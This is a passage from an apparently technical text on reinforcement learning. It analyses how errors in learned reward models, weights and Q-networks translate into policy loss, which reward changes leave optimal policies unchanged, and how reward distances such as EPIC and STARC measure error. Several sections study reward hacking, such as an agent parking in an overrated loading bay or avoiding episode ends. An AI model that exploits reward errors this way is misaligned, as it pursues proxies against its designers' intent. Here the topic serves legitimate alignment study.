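A less careful derivation gives a far weaker bound. The network's values can differ from the true $Q^*$ by as much as $d + e/(1-\gamma)$, and substituting that total into Singh and Yee's bound gives a reward-error term of $2e/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this term is 2,000, whereas the three comparisons limit the loss from the reward error to 20.

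Errors in the reward model and the Q-network have the same weight in the formula, but values are usually much larger than rewards. A policy that earns 0.6 per step has a value of 60 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An error of 0.1 is 1/6 of that reward but 1/600 of that value, so the Q-network needs a much smaller relative error than the reward model to reach the same absolute error.

On the other hand, $d$ is easier to check than $e$. Measuring $d$ directly requires knowing the optimal values, but Singh and Yee point out that it is at most $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\beta$ is the largest difference between an estimate and its expected Bellman target. The agent can estimate $\beta$ from its own data, but it can't check $e$ this way because the Bellman target contains the learned reward, not the true one.

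### A fast loop and a slow loop

Suppose the warehouse cart chooses once between two endless loops. Per step, the fast loop earns 1 for speed and causes 0.5 of damage, while the slow loop earns 0.7 and causes 0.1. The reward is speed minus $w$ times damage, and the true weight is $w = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each loop's value is 100 times its reward per step.

| Damage weight | Value of fast loop | Value of slow loop | Choice | Largest reward error $e$ | Limit on policy loss | Actual policy loss |
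|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 50 | 60 | Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 62 | Slow | 0.10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 63 | Fast | 0.15 | 30 | 10 |

With a learned weight of 0.8, both values are wrong, and the fast loop's is off by 10, but the cart still chooses the correct loop. With a weight of 0.7, it chooses the fast loop and loses 10 in true value. The choice changes at $w = 0.75$, where the loops tie because $1 - 0.5w = 0.7 - 0.1w$.

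The learned values change smoothly across this threshold, but the true value of the cart's policy jumps. At a weight of 0.76, the cart takes the slow loop, which has a learned value of 62.4 and a true value of 60. At 0.74, it takes the fast loop, which has a learned value of 63 and a true value of 50, so someone watching only the Q-values would see a small improvement.

The bound on the values is exact here. With a weight of 0.7, the largest reward error is 0.15 and the fast loop's value moves by 15. The bound on the policy loss is less tight. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes a similar bound for state values as quite likely loose. For the cart, the bound is loose because too low a damage weight overstates the value of both loops, so part of the error cancels when they are compared. The loss can reach the bound when the errors are in opposite directions.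 If the reward model overstated the fast loop's reward by 0.05 per step and understated the slow loop's by 0.05, both would appear to be worth 55. A cart that then chose the fast loop would lose 10, which is exactly the limit of $2 \times 0.05/(1-0.99)$.

### The action gap

The action gap in a state is the difference between the Q-values of its best and second-best actions. A reward error can lower the best action's value by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ and raise another's by at most the same amount. The best action therefore stays best in any state where

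$$Q^*(s,a^*) - \max_{a \ne a^*} Q^*(s,a) > \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

If the Q-network also errs by up to $d$, the gap must exceed $2e/(1-\gamma) + 2d$ to guarantee that the chosen action stays the same. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) uses the same rule for a related method that learns state values instead of action values. There, an error of size $L$ in the scores can change the chosen action only where the gap is at most $2L$.

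The cart's gap is 10, so the condition guarantees the right choice for any reward error below 0.05, which corresponds to a damage weight above 0.9. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the choice stays right down to a weight of 0.75.

The condition can be far too strict when two actions lead to the same future. Suppose the cart may also wait for one step, without reward, before it enters a loop. Entering the slow loop now is worth 60 and entering it one step later is worth 59.4, a gap of 0.6. The condition guarantees the right choice between them only for errors below 0.003. Yet waiting would not look better until a reward model overstated the reward for waiting and understated the slow loop's reward by more than 0.3 each. An error in the slow loop's reward moves both Q-values almost equally, while the formula assumes they could move in opposite directions.

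A small gap also limits the loss from a mistake. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) explains that noise does the most harm when it is similar in size to the gap. If the gap is much larger, the agent rarely confuses the actions, and if it is much smaller, confusing them loses little. This reasoning applies to a single decision, and repeated mistakes can lose far more. The cart loses 0.6 by waiting once and all 60 by waiting at every step. The paper adds that bias can spread from state to state through the updates and make even a clearly inferior action look best if it leads to a heavily biased region. A fixed reward model's errors act as bias because they do not average out.

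The agent's overall loss therefore depends on how common small gaps are. Suppose the share of states with a gap below $t$ is proportional to $t$. An error of size $L$ then causes mistakes in a share of states proportional to $L$, and each mistake loses at most $2L$, so the average loss per decision is proportional to $L^2$. Halving the error would cut that loss to a quarter. Kolomeytsev proves a general version of this result and shows that the exponent cannot be improved. Experiments in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) also support the importance of the gap. A simple change to the Bellman update that widens the gap significantly improved performance.

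### Errors in the weight vector

The two-loop example had a single wrong weight. With several objectives, let $\mathbf r(s,a)$ be the vector of true rewards, $w$ the true weight vector and $\hat w$ the one used in training. If the separate rewards are exact, the error in the combined reward is

$$|(\hat w - w)^\top \mathbf r(s,a)| \le \|\hat w - w\|\, r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the greatest length of any reward vector. The right-hand side can take the place of $e$ in every bound so far, so the policy loss is at most $2 r_{\max}\|\hat w - w\|/(1-\gamma)$. If each reward model also errs by up to $e_i$, then $e$ grows by $\sum_i |\hat w_i|\, e_i$.

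This version is convenient because it needs only the distance between two weight vectors, but it is looser. The fast loop's reward vector, $(1, -0.5)$, has a length of about 1.12. For a damage weight of 0.7, this gives a bound of 67, compared with 30 from the largest reward error and an actual loss of 10. The bound is looser because the length includes the speed reward, even though the weight on speed was correct.

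Barreto and colleagues proved the bound for an agent that has already learned policies for several weight vectors and then meets a new one. For each policy, the agent stores the expected discounted sum of every objective, called the policy's successor features. For the cart, these are $(100, -50)$ for the fast loop and $(70, -10)$ for the slow one. If the managers correct the damage weight from 0.7 to 1, the fast loop is worth 50 and the slow loop 60, so the cart can switch to the slow loop without retraining. The loss depends on the distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones, plus any error in the stored sums.

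One experiment tested the reuse of old policies in a deep Q-network that moved a simulated robot arm to target positions. The agent trained on four of twelve targets, and its performance on the other eight also improved. The experiment used known features and exact weights, so it supports reusing old policies more than it tests the effect of a wrong weight.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested wrong weights in four of their nine cases. When the penalty for lane changes in a traffic simulator was too small, the true reward fell suddenly once the agent's network was large enough. Too small a penalty for acceleration did no harm, and neither did too low a weight on health in a pandemic simulator. They also list the fourth case, an Atari game with too small a penalty for jerky movement, as harmless, but longer training on such a reward eventually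 lowered the true reward. None of these agents used deep Q-learning. A threshold like the cart's 0.75 would produce this mix of harmless cases and one abrupt failure, although Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability and not the weight.

### Why a low average error is weak comfort

All the bounds so far use the largest error anywhere, but researchers usually measure a reward model's average error on a set of examples. Suppose the cart can also park in a loading bay, where the true reward is 0 and the learned reward is 1. If the bay accounts for 0.1% of the data and the reward model is exact everywhere else, its average error is only 0.001, although its largest error is 1.

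If the cart can stay in the bay, the learned reward gives parking a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The true value of parking is 0, and the slow loop is worth 60. The cart therefore parks and loses 60 because of an average reward error of 0.001. If 0.001 had been the largest error anywhere, the cart could have lost at most 0.2.

A test set drawn from the same data gives little protection, since a sample of 1,000 random steps has a 37% chance of containing none from the bay. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises the more basic objection that a test set can only establish accuracy on its own distribution, which an agent optimising the learned reward will leave.

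More data from the same source may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly. With unlimited data, the model becomes the best approximation for the policy that produced the data, but that approximation is generally not the best for policies reached later in training.

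The uniform limit $e$ avoids these problems, but it may be too large to be useful. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects it as a description of reward hacking because in many realistic cases the learned or hand-written reward is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

A small $e$ is meaningful only relative to the reward's scale. If one loop gives a true reward of 0.001 per step and another gives −0.001, a reward model that swaps them has a largest error of only 0.002 but makes the worst policy look best. Skalse and colleagues therefore standardise two rewards before comparing them, removing differences, such as scale, that cannot affect the ranking of policies. They prove that the resulting distance bounds the worst-case policy loss from above and below, as a fraction of the range of achievable returns. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random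 environments, one version of the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the policy loss, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures.

### Weighting errors by where the policy goes

A more informative bound counts each error as often as the policy meets it. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Laidlaw and colleagues use this distribution, the occupancy measure, to write a policy's return as an average reward. Since the return is then linear in the reward, the error in a policy's value is exactly

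$$\hat V^\pi - V^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\hat r - r\right]$$

where $V^\pi$ is the true value from the starting point and $\hat V^\pi$ the value under the learned reward. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same identity with an extra term for agents that also learn a model of the environment's transitions.

Repeating the three comparisons with this identity gives the policy loss of $\hat\pi$:

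$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi^*}}[r - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\hat\pi}}[\hat r - r]\Bigr)$$

The first average is how much the reward model underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. With a damage weight of 0.7, the model overrates the slow loop by 0.03 per step and the fast loop by 0.15. The bound is $100 \times (-0.03 + 0.15) = 12$, close to the actual loss of 10 and much tighter than the uniform limit of 30. With a weight of 0.8, the chosen and best policies are the same, so the two averages cancel and the bound is 0.

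Designers can estimate the second average by asking people to judge clips of the trained agent, as Ibarz and colleagues did throughout training. The first average is harder to estimate because nobody knows the best policy, but good demonstrations can stand in for that policy.

Before training, the chosen policy is unknown too, so theorists assume that no relevant policy visits any state and action more than $C$ times as often as they occur in the data. Each such policy's average error is then at most $C$ times the average error on the data. The loading bay makes up 0.1% of the data, but the parked cart spends all its time there, so $C = 1{,}000$. The average error on the data is 0.001, so the bound is $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$ per step, which equals the actual error. If a policy visits a state that never occurs in the data, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. *When Does Trajectory-Level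 Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the same ratio to squared errors, and *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) assumes one common limit for all deterministic policies.

A better algorithm can't remove this dependence in the worst case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that if the available reward models have an approximation error of $\varepsilon$, then for every learner there is some true reward that makes its policy loss at least of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. More samples shrink a second term in the bound but not this one. The hard cases in the proof may change as the sample grows, so the theorem does not rule out success on one fixed task with enough data.

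Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with the policy that produced the data instead of the best one. Their bound measures improvements in average reward per step, in standard deviations of the true and learned rewards on the data. If the two rewards have a correlation of $\rho$ there, the true improvement is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{learned improvement} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

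Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the data. With a correlation of 0.9 and $\chi^2 = 1$, any improvement in the learned reward above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees an improvement in the true reward. For the parked cart, $\chi^2$ is 999, and the learned improvement would have to exceed 13.8 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

Small changes in actions can produce large changes in occupancy. In a diabetes simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the original but over time took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The effect of a reward error also depends on the environment. If other vehicles push the cart out of the loading bay after one step, the same error adds only 1 to its value instead of 100. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference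 to Misspecified Human Models*, decline to bound performance in an unknown environment because its dynamics may amplify small disagreements between rewards. The uniform bound limits the amplification to a factor of 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but only if $e$ also covers the states that the new environment makes reachable.

### A wrong reward or a badly learned one?

A bad policy can come from either term of $2(e+d)/(1-\gamma)$, and the agent's behaviour alone may not show which. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with tabular Q-learning on a grid of 25 cells. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner, eight moves away. Two pits end the episode with a reward of −10, and the nearer one is four moves from the start. Every other move gives a reward of −0.1, and $\gamma = 0.95$.

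Jueng then raised the reward for falling into a pit. Since the grid is small, he could calculate the best policy for each edited reward exactly. Walking to the goal is worth 6.38. Walking to a pit with reward $R$ is worth

$$0.95^3 R - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 0.857R - 0.285$$

Under the edited reward, the goal is still the best destination when $R < 7.774$. The pit ties with it at $R = 7.774$ and is the best destination for any larger $R$.

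| Pit reward | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Best policy for the edited reward | What Q-learning learned in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, all 10 |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, all 10 |

With a pit reward of 20, the best policy under the wrong reward was to enter the pit, and the agent learned it. Walking to the goal was still the best policy with a pit reward of 5, but the agent failed to find it. The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent kept falling in before it could learn the goal's value. Jueng admits to first misreading this case as reward hacking.

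If the original −10 is the true reward, both policies have a true value of −8.86 and lose 15.24. The uniform bound for a perfectly trained agent allows losses of up to 600 and 1,200 because it assumes the agent can collect the error at every step, whereas a pit gives its reward only once.

The edit to +5 still harmed learning, however, since with the original rewards Q-learning reached the best return at every exploration rate Jueng tried. The edit did not change the best policy, but it changed which experience the agent collected, and this made the Q-values wrong. In the bound, this error in the Q-values counts towards $d$, even though an error in the reward caused it. A reward error can therefore change the policy that an agent learns even when it is too small to change the best policy.

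No one can calculate the best policy for an Atari game in this way, but comparing the agent with one good reference policy, such as a human demonstration, gives a partial test. If the reference earns more learned reward than the agent, the agent has not optimised the learned reward well. If the agent earns more learned reward but less true reward, the error is in the reward model. On the grid, the reference is the walk to the goal, which scores 6.38. The agent scores 4.00 when the pit gives a reward of 5, and 16.86 when it gives 20.

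## Which reward errors leave the best policy unchanged?

On Jueng's grid, raising the pit's reward to 5 left the best route unchanged only because the goal happened to be worth more. Some other changes, however large, preserve the best policy in every environment. The error bounds don't reflect this. If a reward model adds 1 to every reward in an endless task with $\gamma = 0.99$, the uniform bound allows a policy loss of 200, but the actual loss is 0.

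### Three harmless changes

In a task that never ends, three kinds of change preserve the best policy whatever the transition probabilities:

| Change | New reward | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by $\lambda > 0$ | $\lambda r$ | $\lambda Q(s,a)$ |
| Adding a constant $c$ at every step | $r + c$ | $Q(s,a) + c/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Potential-based shaping | $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ |

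Scaling the reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$ to every return, which doesn't change the ranking either.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced the third change in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of guiding an agent with extra rewards during training. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, and each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over $n$ steps the extra rewards add up to

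$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. If the potential is bounded, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to 0 as the run continues. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. All the Q-values in a state therefore shift by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

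Suppose the potential is minus the warehouse cart's distance from the loading bay, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A cart that starts three steps away, drives straight to the bay and stays there collects extra rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, for a discounted total of 3. A cart that shuttles forever between three and two steps away alternately collects 1.2 and −0.7, for the same discounted total. A bonus of 1 for every step towards the bay, with no penalty for backing away, would instead give the first cart a discounted total of 2.71 and the second 5.26, so the cart would learn to shuttle.

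Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from scaling, any change without the potential-based form leads to a suboptimal policy in some environment. Adding a constant $c$ does have this form, with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

### What comparisons and demonstrations leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which reward functions are consistent with unlimited data of a given kind. It assumes that judges and demonstrators behave exactly as the learning algorithm supposes. The table lists the paper's main results and one from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* on clips of equal length. The table omits rewards for transitions that can never happen.

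| Data | What stays undetermined | Can this change the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips of all lengths | Nothing | No |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips of one length | At least an added constant | Yes, if the task can end at different times |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with one potential shared by all starting states | No |
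| Error-free comparisons of clips | Scale, and in some tasks everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are 0 | Yes, in some tasks |
| Demonstrations of every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No |
| Demonstrations with random mistakes, rarer the more they cost | Shaping, and how a reward is divided among possible next states | No |

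The first row depends on an unusual comparison that Skalse and colleagues make between a one-step clip and an empty clip, whose total reward is 0. If judges choose the step with probability $P$, its reward must be $\log\bigl(P/(1-P)\bigr)$, so a step that judges prefer to the empty clip 73% of the time has a reward of 1. People would struggle to make this comparison. The result also requires the judges' errors to follow the assumed formula exactly.

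Judges who never make mistakes reveal less, because their answers show only the order of the clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example with a gamble. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability. The agent should take the gamble if the win is worth 11, which makes the average 0.5, but not if it is worth 9, which makes the average −0.5. An error-free judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so no number of comparisons between these outcomes can determine the right action.

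Demonstrations leave much more of the reward undetermined, though little of this matters if the environment stays the same. A driver who never takes a wrong turn doesn't reveal whether the penalty for one is 0.1 or 1,000. Any reward that keeps the driver's choices optimal fits the data, and an agent trained on it would drive the same way. But if the usual route is blocked, the agent has to choose among turns whose rewards the demonstrations never determined.

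The error in the last row of the table causes a similar problem when the reward depends on the next state. Suppose a turn on a slippery floor leads to aisle A or aisle B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either aisle, and another gives 2 for A and 0 for B. Both average 1, so their Q-values are the same. After a repair that makes the turn always lead to B, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, rewards with identical Q-values in the old environment can have any average in the new one. Reward models that take only the current state and action as input avoid this particular ambiguity.

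### The constant that equal clips cannot fix

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether a learned reward is off by a constant, because adding $c$ to every reward adds $nc$ to the total for both $n$-step clips. More labels of this kind don't help, since every value of $c$ fits them equally well.

In a task that can end, the constant may decide what the agent does. Suppose the cart is one step from a goal worth 1, the episode ends when it arrives, and every other true reward is 0. With a constant $c$ added to each step, arriving now is worth $1 + c$, while staying away forever is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$. Staying away is better when

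$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} > 1 + c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold is about 0.0101, or roughly 1% of the goal's reward. With $c = 0.015$, reaching the goal is worth 1.015 and waiting forever is worth 1.5, so an agent with perfect Q-values never reaches the goal. The threshold is the same at any distance from the goal. If an ending instead gives a reward of −1 and every other reward is 0, a constant below −0.0101 makes the agent seek that ending.

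The shaping formula shows why adding a constant $c$ to every reward is harmless only in endless tasks. A state that ends the episode must have a potential of 0, because no later step could cancel any other value. If every other state has a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$, shaping adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the reward on the last step. This makes up for all the later additions of $c$ that the agent misses by finishing. A reward model that has shifted by a constant adds only $c$ on that step.

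Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from the agent, so adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change the best policy, because the agent keeps receiving $c$ after a restart. Without this step, setting the average learned reward to 0 would not have been enough. For example, if every move has a reward of $-1$ until a cart reaches its goal, subtracting the average makes every reward 0, and reaching the goal no longer increases the total reward.

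Comparing clips of different lengths can in principle determine the constant, but the evidence is weak. If a 25-step clip and a 20-step clip would otherwise tie, a constant of 0.0101 raises the probability of choosing the longer one from 0.5 to about 0.513. Distinguishing those probabilities at two standard errors would take roughly 6,300 judgements. If the clips differed by 20 steps, it would take only about 400.

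In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) describe a way to make ordinary clips differ in how many learned rewards they contain. If an episode ends partway through a clip, they fill the remaining steps with transitions whose reward is fixed at 0. A clip that reaches the goal on its fifth step then contains five learned rewards, while one that never reaches it contains 25, so a constant added to every learned reward no longer cancels when the two are compared. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, an earlier study by Knox's group, found that standard reward learning without this remedy failed catastrophically in grid worlds, with both human and scripted judges.

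The remedy is only partial. In the 2023 study, learned rewards often still favoured ending the episode or avoiding its end. For tasks without discounting, Knox and colleagues traced this to loops, which are routes that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it without limit and should never finish. If every loop has a negative total, it should always finish. Potential-based shaping adds exactly 0 to a loop's total when $\gamma = 1$, but adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the total by $c$ for each step. Over 1,080 runs, the researchers compared agents that maximised the long-run total of a learned function with agents that took the action it scored highest. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and whether the highest loop total was positive or negative correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

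### Scale inside a combination

Scaling is harmless for a single reward but not for one reward in a weighted sum. If reward model $i$ comes out $\lambda_i$ times too large, the sum becomes

$$\sum_i w_i \lambda_i\, r_i(s,a)$$

and the effective weight on objective $i$ is $w_i\lambda_i$. In the earlier two-loop example, speed and damage had equal weights, and the slow loop was better by 0.6 to 0.5 per step. If the speed model's outputs are twice as large, the fast loop scores $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and the slow loop $1.4 - 0.1 = 1.3$. The cart switches to the fast loop, although each reward model on its own would still lead to the best policy for its objective.

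Constants and shaping do not cause this problem in an endless task, because a weighted sum of constants is a constant and a weighted sum of potentials is a potential.

The relative scale of rewards learned from comparisons depends on how consistently the judges answer. Suppose the judges for speed choose the faster of two clips 73% of the time, and the judges for safety choose the safer one 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward difference of 1 for speed and 2.9 for safety. If the two rewards are added with equal weights, safety counts almost three times as much, perhaps only because damage is easier to see on a screen than speed.

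Designers often bring separate rewards to a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over some set of clips. This replaces the weight $w_i$ with $w_i/\sigma_i$, so the trade-off now depends partly on the clips. If the clips show only the fast loop and the slow loop, normalisation with equal weights always produces a tie, because it makes the gap in speed and the gap in damage equal in size, whether the damage is a scratch or a broken leg.

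Other clips in the set change the result further. Suppose 45% of the steps come from each loop and the remaining 10% show crashes, with a speed of 0 and damage of 3. The standard deviation is then about 0.29 for speed and 0.83 for damage. Dividing each term by its standard deviation gives damage about 0.35 times the weight of speed, well below the 0.75 at which the cart changes loops, so it takes the fast one. Including more crashes has lowered the weight on damage. If the designer recomputes the standard deviations as crashes become rarer, the trade-off shifts during training, even if nobody intended it to.

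Normalising on a fixed set of clips stops this drift, but whoever chose the clips still sets the trade-off. Judgements that involve both objectives at once are a better basis for the trade-off, because they show how much speed a person would give up to avoid a given amount of damage.

### Why harmless errors can still disturb training

The proofs concern the best policy for each reward, which a Q-network may fail to find. The scale of the rewards can matter even with a single reward model, which is why Ibarz and colleagues normalised theirs. Multiplying every reward by 0.01 reduces a gap of 10 between two actions' Q-values to 0.1. If the Q-network's errors do not shrink proportionally, it may no longer rank the two actions correctly.

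For soft actor-critic, which PEBBLE uses, scaling the rewards changes even the best policy. The objective includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, and larger rewards make this bonus relatively smaller. If the bonus keeps the same weight, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1 might take the better one 73% of the time. If multiplying the rewards by ten widens the difference to 10, the agent takes the better action more than 99.99% of the time and explores far less.

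An added constant also affects exploration. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping an agent's rewards with a potential $\Phi$ leads to the same updates as adding $\Phi$ to its initial Q-values instead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 0.05 to every reward is shaping with a constant potential of −5, so it has the same effect as starting every Q-value 5 lower. In a table that starts at 0, the value of the first action the cart tries then rises above those of the untried ones, and a greedy cart keeps choosing it. A constant of −0.05 has the opposite effect, so the cart moves on to untried actions. The effect is less clear in a network, where an update for one action also changes the values of others.

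Shaping can help or hurt learning, depending on the potential. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. With it, the shaped reward averages 0 for every optimal action and is negative on average for every other action, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning on 100 small tasks and found that it learned fastest with this reward, more slowly with an approximation learned from comparisons, and slowest with the true reward.

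A badly chosen potential can slow convergence and waste exploration (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). A Q-network also has to learn the potential, because it is part of every Q-value. If the potential varies by 1,000 between states while the values of the best two actions differ by 0.6, an error of 0.1% of that range is 1, which is larger than the gap between the actions.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

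A useful measure of a reward model's error should ignore changes that cannot affect the best policy. Ibarz and colleagues checked this informally by plotting the learned reward against the true one. A straight line would mean that the two differ only by scale and a constant. For Q\*bert, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over 25 steps but closely matched the game score over 1,000 steps. Both potential-based shaping, whose contributions cancel over a long run, and ordinary errors that average out would produce this pattern.

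In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They wanted to compare rewards without training an agent, partly because a trained agent's behavior may not reveal an error in the reward. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, so the error shows only when A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

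EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward for arriving in $s'$ and subtracts $\Phi(s')$ from the reward for leaving it. The second term includes that subtraction, multiplied by $\gamma$, which cancels the addition. The third term removes $\Phi(s)$ in the same way, and the last removes what remains, including any added constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation is unaffected by scale, so rewards that differ only by the three harmless changes are at distance 0, while opposite rewards are at distance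 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the policy loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|r\|}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\|r\|$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ says how much more often the relevant optimal policies make any transition than it occurs in the chosen set, much like the coverage ratio $C$ in the earlier bounds. The guarantee extends to environments with other transition probabilities, as long as $K$ covers them, but it is very loose. With $K = 1$, $\|r\| = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, even a correlation of 0.98 allows a loss of 160, when rewards between −1 and 1 could never produce a loss above 200. In their experiments the distance was more informative than this and predicted how well trained policies would do.

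EPIC also has practical limits. Its standard form needs rewards for transitions between arbitrary pairs of states, and many of these transitions never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this tests a learned reward outside its training data, where its outputs are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that the exact calculation requires every transition, so it is feasible only in small environments and must be approximated in larger ones.

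STARC, the distance that came closest to tracking policy loss in the random environments described earlier, uses the actual transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues, who introduced it, prove that no measure of EPIC's type can guarantee a small policy loss relative to the range of achievable returns. On the slippery floor, for example, two rewards might both give 1,000 when the turn leads to aisle A and −1,000 when it leads to aisle B. These large terms average 0, so they don't change any policy's expected return, but they make the two rewards look almost identical. If the small remaining parts of the rewards have opposite signs, the best policy for one is the worst for the other. This doesn't contradict the bound of Gleave and colleagues, because the large terms also make $\|r\|$ large.

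STARC removes such terms before comparing the rewards, but its result then applies to only one environment. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower limit on policy loss in every environment, since in some environments actions have no effect and all policies get the same return. STARC can give a lower limit because it takes the environment into account.

Both distances require a reference reward to compare with the learned one. Benchmarks have a true reward, but real tasks usually do not. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and putting more trust in those that agree, although models trained on the same biased judgements could agree and all be wrong. The distances also don't detect training difficulties, since adding a potential that disrupts training leaves the reward at distance 0 from the original.

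When a reward combines several objectives, comparing each objective's reward separately can miss an error in their sum. In the two-loop example, the doubled speed reward is at EPIC distance 0 from the true speed reward, and the damage reward is exact. But their sum ranks the loops in the wrong order, so on data from those two loops its distance from the true combined reward is 1, the maximum.

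## What happens when the assumed model of human judgement is wrong?

The proofs about harmless reward changes assume that judges' answers exactly follow the learning algorithm's model of human judgement. If they don't, even unlimited comparisons can lead to a wrong reward.

The standard fit assumes that judges add up the rewards of the steps in each clip, weighting every step equally, and ignore what would happen after the clip. It also assumes that their error rate depends only on the difference between the two sums, through the Bradley-Terry formula, and that all judges share one set of values. Judges with conflicting goals, like those in the LEMUR experiments, break the last assumption, but the other three can fail even with a single judge.

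Weighting every step of a clip equally is inconsistent with the discounting usually used in Q-learning. Ibarz and colleagues summed rewards over 25-step clips without discounting, but their Q-network used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the last step of a clip only 79% of the weight of the first. Suppose one clip earns 1 on its first step and another earns 1.2 on its last. The second clip has the higher undiscounted total, but with discounting the first is ahead, by 1 to 0.94. The mismatch is small for clips of under two seconds and grows with their length.

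Single-step clips avoid the mismatch but provide no information about discounting, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in 50 steps. The later reward has a discounted value of 1.21 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.73 at $\gamma = 0.98$. Judges who compare single steps can show that 2 is better than 1, but the designer's choice of $\gamma$ determines which reward the agent pursues.

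### Judging how far a clip falls short

People probably think about what will happen after a clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip therefore has the higher summed reward, even though the car is about to crash.

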